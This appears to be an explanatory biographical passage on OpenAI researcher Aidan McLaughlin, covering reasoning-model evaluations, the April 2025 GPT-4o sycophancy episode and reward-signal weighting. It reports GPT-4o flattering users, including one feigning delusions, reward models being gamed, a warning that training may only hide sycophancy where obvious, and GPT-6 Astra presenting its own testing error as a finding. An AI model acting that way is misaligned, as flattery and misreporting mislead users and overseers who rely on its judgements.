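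*TasteVal* also tests longer thinking. In one set-up, Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It was 1.38 times as efficient as at its usual maximum effort, and cost 53% more. Jaffe and Sherburn equate the gain with 1.4 months of progress in new models, which is the kind of trade McLaughlin had wanted from reasoning models. The confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no gain, but efficiency rose across the four levels of thinking they tried.

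Epoch AI, a research group, tested six models on its own staff's work, where quality is harder to measure. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts.

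In an October report on earlier models, *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. However, Epoch had dropped basic chart-making from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

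Ease of grading is only part of the difference between these evaluations. Epoch's tasks also require a model to gather context and use several tools. Epoch compares the results with a fixed professional standard, while *TasteVal* compares models with experts who had limited time and computing power. None of those experts' final submissions, and none of the 540 labelled submissions from models, contained a component that was new to the research literature.

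*IdeaTaste* (2026) found that AI agents had a similar weakness in choosing what to research. It compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the work of human researchers in four areas, and the agents fell well short. Producing more ideas with groups of agents up to 17 times larger did not solve the problem, as results levelled off well below the human level.

The essay was right that reasoning models would be strongest where success is easy to check, and that difference was still visible two years later. Its claim about transfer fits the evidence from small open models but was too absolute. McLaughlin was wrong to doubt that GPT-4.5 would appear. He also wrote that it was "unclear" whether reasoning models would be very useful even for coding, yet by 2026 Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI agent to program every experiment, including those of the human experts.

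### The X account and "big model smell"

McLaughlin posts on X as @aidan_mclau and had about 47,200 followers in June 2026. Before he joined OpenAI, he used the account to predict progress from larger models. He wrote in his 2024 essay that anyone who followed him there would know he had been "incredibly bullish on model scaling". He refers to models by exact version names such as gpt-4-0314, which suggests that he was writing for developers and others who follow AI closely. He also describes a conversation with OpenAI's reasoning team in the essay, which shows that he had contacts inside the company.

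He discusses AI products and their users as well as research. TBPN's *OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin on model naming chaos* (2025) summarises an interview on 1 April 2025 in which he defended "wrappers", products that developers build on another company's model. He argued that the label had scared founders away from useful and profitable ideas. Speaking for himself, not OpenAI, he also said the industry should start thinking about the welfare of AI models before the issue becomes urgent.

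In the same interview he explained "big model smell", a phrase he says he coined around Claude 3 Opus, a large Anthropic model from 2024. It refers to a kind of presence that benchmarks don't capture but that becomes obvious when people push a model to extremes, for example with very long texts or unfamiliar problems. By then he was using GPT-4.5 every day outside work. He said it was the first model in which he had noticed a big improvement in humour, at least in short pieces, though its longer jokes still failed at the punchline. GPT-4.5 was his employer's product, but his preference for it matches what he had written before he joined OpenAI.

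The phrase names something McLaughlin had already tried to explain in the essay. He found o1-preview very good at unfamiliar tasks and attributed this to its size, not its reasoning. OpenAI had not disclosed the model's size, so he inferred it partly from the price and partly from how much the model behaved like the original GPT-4. His argument is therefore partly circular, because he inferred the model's size partly from its behavior and then used its size to explain its behavior. He also favored Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the middle of Anthropic's range, which he said felt "more generally capable".

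Epoch's results support the idea that benchmarks can miss important differences. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on its index of benchmark scores, but Hong found them 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. This gap does not show that the better model was larger. In a fairer test of "big model smell", people would compare models of different, known sizes with the same post-training in long conversations, without knowing which was which.

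## Post-training and model behavior at OpenAI, 2025 to 2026

On 13 January 2025 McLaughlin announced on X that he had joined OpenAI "to work on model design". He wrote that he was looking forward to working on "agi character and capabilities", and compared the job to shooting an arrow into space, where a tiny difference in aim leads to a very distant destination. A copy of the post is on SuperX, a third-party site that collects posts from X.

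Less than six weeks earlier, in a post on 4 December 2024, he had written that OpenAI had "no leading model", that o1 was too expensive and that "gpt-4o sucks". At the end of January he asked his followers to help him fix GPT-4o's "slop", his word for its annoying habits. He asked for one-sentence examples, promised to answer every comment and got 366 replies.

TBPN Digest calls McLaughlin a "model designer" in its summary of an April 2025 interview. He calls himself a "research scientist" on his X profile and writes on his site that he researches reinforcement learning. He does not name a team in his announcement, on his X profile or on his site, and no known source places him on the Model Behavior team, the OpenAI research group that worked on the personality of its models.

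### What work on model behavior involves

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to review a business plan that depends on an unrealistic sales forecast. The model could praise the plan, tactfully question the forecast or call the whole idea hopeless. Developers have to decide which response they want, then train the model to respond in the same spirit in millions of other conversations.

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains models to follow it. Developers first fine-tune a pre-trained model on ideal responses written by people or by other models. They then train it with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score its responses for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and whether users like them. The weight that developers give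 each signal affects how the model behaves.

Before a launch, staff run automated tests, safety checks and an A/B test in which a small number of users try the new version. "Experienced model designers" also talk to the model and judge how it feels to use, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check".

Developers can also change behavior through the system prompt, without training. But VentureBeat (2025) reported that Joanne Jang, then head of Model Behavior, considered system prompts too blunt for subtle behavior such as disagreeing gracefully. OpenAI was relying more on training for that.

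### The TBPN interview

On 1 April 2025 McLaughlin appeared on the technology show TBPN and discussed his work. He joked that OpenAI had "dug its own grave" with its model names, which confused even him, though he designed and tested models all day.

His defense of "wrappers" drew on his time as a founder building on OpenAI's models. His main example was Manus, an AI agent that became popular although OpenAI already had two similar products, Deep Research and Operator. A common worry about wrappers is that the model's owner will copy them. In his December 2024 post, McLaughlin had accused OpenAI of putting great effort into "killing startups" and said it had not managed to kill any. By April he worked for OpenAI, which earns money when developers build wrappers, but his view had not changed.

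He had already liked GPT-4.5 at the end of February, when he spent an evening answering comments on X with the model's replies.

He called for early attention to the welfare of AI models, arguing that their internal states might matter as they became much more intelligent. Those states might also matter economically, he argued, if models in a "good spot" worked better. He did not claim that current systems feel pain, but he said videos of people kicking robot dogs disturbed him because of where the technology was heading. In August 2024, he had made a stronger claim, posting that language models were "obviously conscious".

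McLaughlin also doubted that AI agents would have a viral success like the one GPT-4o's image generator had just had. People can judge a picture in about three seconds, but the most valuable work by agents may take much longer to assess. The same difficulty arises in training a model on users' reactions, as OpenAI found later that month.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The company expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance.

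Users soon complained that ChatGPT praised almost anything. In one widely shared example, a Reddit user proposed selling "shit on a stick" as a joke gift, and ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000. It also praised the clarity of a user who was pretending to have paranoid delusions. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, wrote that ChatGPT had called her outline material "absolutely pivotal". She enjoyed the praise until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her an idea was second-rate.

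By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that GPT-4o was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt (also called a system message). McLaughlin announced the change on X on Monday morning, San Francisco time, as "our first fix to remedy 4o's glazing/sycophancy". He wrote that OpenAI had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" but had found an "antidote". He expected the model to be slightly better already and to keep improving during the week.

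He did not mention a rollback, but OpenAI began one the same day, 28 April. Restoring the previous version took about 24 hours.

The developer Simon Willison asked whether anyone had copies of the system prompt from before and after the fix, and a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had both. Willison compared them in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025). The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one told it to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

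### Was the prompt to blame?

The leaked prompts seemed to confirm McLaughlin's explanation, and Willison at first described the old prompt as the cause. He later added an update saying that OpenAI had confirmed the "vibe" line was not the cause, and that other observers reported it had been in the prompt for much longer. The new prompt was a temporary measure while OpenAI rolled back the model.

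Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, pointed out that OpenAI had changed the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) as well as its system prompt. McLaughlin had quoted Lambert, a post-training researcher, in his 2024 essay on reasoning models.

If the "vibe" line was older, GPT-4o had already used it without causing a similar outcry, so the line could not have produced the problem alone, though it might have made the new model worse. An instruction not to flatter can reduce flattery whatever its cause, so the success of the fix does not identify the cause. OpenAI could separate the effects of the prompt and the weights by testing the old and new weights with each prompt, but its account includes no such comparison.

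In that account, published on 2 May, OpenAI attributed the problem mainly to training. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It also believed that user ratings had probably amplified the shift because they can favor agreeable answers.

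An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank review of the business plan 9 points and a flattering one 5, while the signal from user ratings gives them 4 and 9. If *w* is the weight on user ratings, the total reward is:

reward = (1 − *w*) × main signal + *w* × user ratings

| Weight on user ratings | Frank review | Flattering review |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.00 | 5.00 |
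| 25% | 7.75 | 6.00 |
| 50% | 6.50 | 7.00 |

Training favors the frank review until user ratings carry more than about 44% of the weight, and then it favors the flattering one. Two changes that each moved 25 percentage points of weight to user ratings would look harmless when tested alone, but together they would make training favor the flattering review. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

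In the standard method, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and a network called a reward model learns to predict which they prefer. A thumbs-up applies to a single answer, so Lambert inferred that OpenAI's new signal came from a different kind of reward model, trained to predict users' ratings. He thought this model had probably been too easy to game.

Relying on ratings from ChatGPT's users may have added to the problem, because they judge answers to their own prompts. Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who suspected that sycophancy arises when the same person does both. Someone who has just described their own business plan, for example, is not a neutral judge of a reply that praises it.

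McLaughlin's explanation was therefore incomplete at best, though he was right about when the fix went out. He posted it the morning after the prompt change, four days before OpenAI published its analysis. Will Depue, another OpenAI employee, soon said that training had relied on short-term user feedback, which was closer to the company's explanation.

McLaughlin's known part in the episode is small. He asked for complaints about GPT-4o in January and announced the first fix in April. He wrote "we" in that announcement, but no known source shows that he trained the update, chose its reward signals, wrote either system prompt or approved the launch.

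### Why OpenAI released the update

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was "slightly off", although none specifically reported sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec included a rule against it. The company chose the positive results over the testers' doubts, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

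The A/B test was a weak check on this problem because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had used as a reward. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would probably do well on it.

Lambert thought the choice was understandable, because researchers are used to trusting what they can measure. Some respected people he knew believed that OpenAI had made the model sycophantic on purpose and had withdrawn it only after the backlash. He disagreed and wrote that staff who train model behavior at the leading companies were not trying to increase user retention. OpenAI's account also points to an error, though the company had an obvious interest in that explanation.

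OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when metrics looked good. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try certain updates early.

These measures would help most with obvious flattery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that developers who try to train sycophancy away may instead teach a model not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious". Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote on X that people had noticed GPT-4o's flattery because the model was so bad at it.

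### The Model Behavior team joins Post Training

In August 2025 OpenAI told staff in a memo that its Model Behavior team of about 14 researchers would join the larger Post Training team. TechCrunch saw the memo, and an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the change, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI merges Model Behavior team into Post Training* (2025). The researchers would report to Max Schwarzer, who led Post Training. Jang, the founding leader of Model Behavior, left the team to start OAI Labs, a research group that would invent and prototype new AI interfaces.

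The merger put the people who worked on personality in the same group as those who improved models in other ways after pre-training. That made sense, since the April update had shown that changing reward signals could alter a model's personality. But there is no evidence that the update caused the merger, and it is unknown whether or how the merger affected McLaughlin.

### Work on the GPT-5 series

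On 12 November 2025, McLaughlin wrote that he was "super proud" to have helped train GPT-5.1 Instant. He said it was better than GPT-4o in both emotional and general intelligence, and was the first chat model to use chains of thought. He also called it "likely the safest chatbot in the world", but his post included no test results to support this.

By his own account, McLaughlin's public praise of OpenAI's products is selective. In October 2025 he told another X user that he disagreed with the company about many things but raised them with colleagues instead of posting about them. "Online you only see the things i think are worth defending", he wrote.

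On the 2026 version of his site, McLaughlin writes that he helped train GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3 and 5.5. He does not describe his share of the work, which could be anything from preparing data to running the main reinforcement learning. In posts from September and October 2025, he joked about "my training run", which suggests that he ran some training himself.

The site still lists him at OpenAI. It includes no GPT-6 model, but he may not have updated it, since a paper on AidanBench that appeared at a workshop in 2024 is still listed there as coming online "soon".

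### Human feedback on the scale of pre-training

McLaughlin also writes that he wants to scale "post-training and human feedback to pre-training compute scale". OpenAI would then use as much computation for post-training as for pre-training. He gives no method on the site.

By a common rule of thumb, pre-training takes 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters in the model and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. In reinforcement learning, the model also has to generate its own training material. Generating each token takes about 2*N* operations and training on it takes another 6*N*, for a total of 8*N*. To match the computation used in pre-training, a model of any size would therefore have to generate and train on about three quarters of *D* tokens.

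For a model pre-trained on 10 trillion tokens, that is 7.5 trillion tokens, or 7.5 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. At one minute per answer, a person would need 125 million hours to rate them all, or about 62,500 years of full-time work. Longer answers would mean fewer ratings, but each answer would take longer to read.

Paid raters could not realistically do this, but ChatGPT's users might. The service had about 500 million weekly users in spring 2025. If each rated one answer a week, they would supply 7.5 billion ratings in 15 weeks. But ratings of this kind helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. The other option is to collect far fewer human judgements and train a reward model to imitate them. The reward model could rate billions of answers, but a longer training run would give the language model more opportunity to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

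Another objection is that reinforcement learning uses computation inefficiently. In pre-training, a model learns from every token it predicts, but a good-or-bad rating gives it at most one bit of information about a whole answer. Replying to this argument in October 2025, McLaughlin accepted that reinforcement learning might yield only one bit for every 10,000 tokens, but suggested that this bit could be 10,000 times more valuable than predicting "slop internet tokens".

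This depends on what the bit measures, since a correct proof and a flattered user can each give a model one bit of reward. In 2024 McLaughlin doubted that reinforcement learning would work well where answers are not easy to check. Human feedback could extend it to those areas, but Lambert predicts that learning from human preferences "will never fully be solved", while gains from training on checkable answers will eventually level off.
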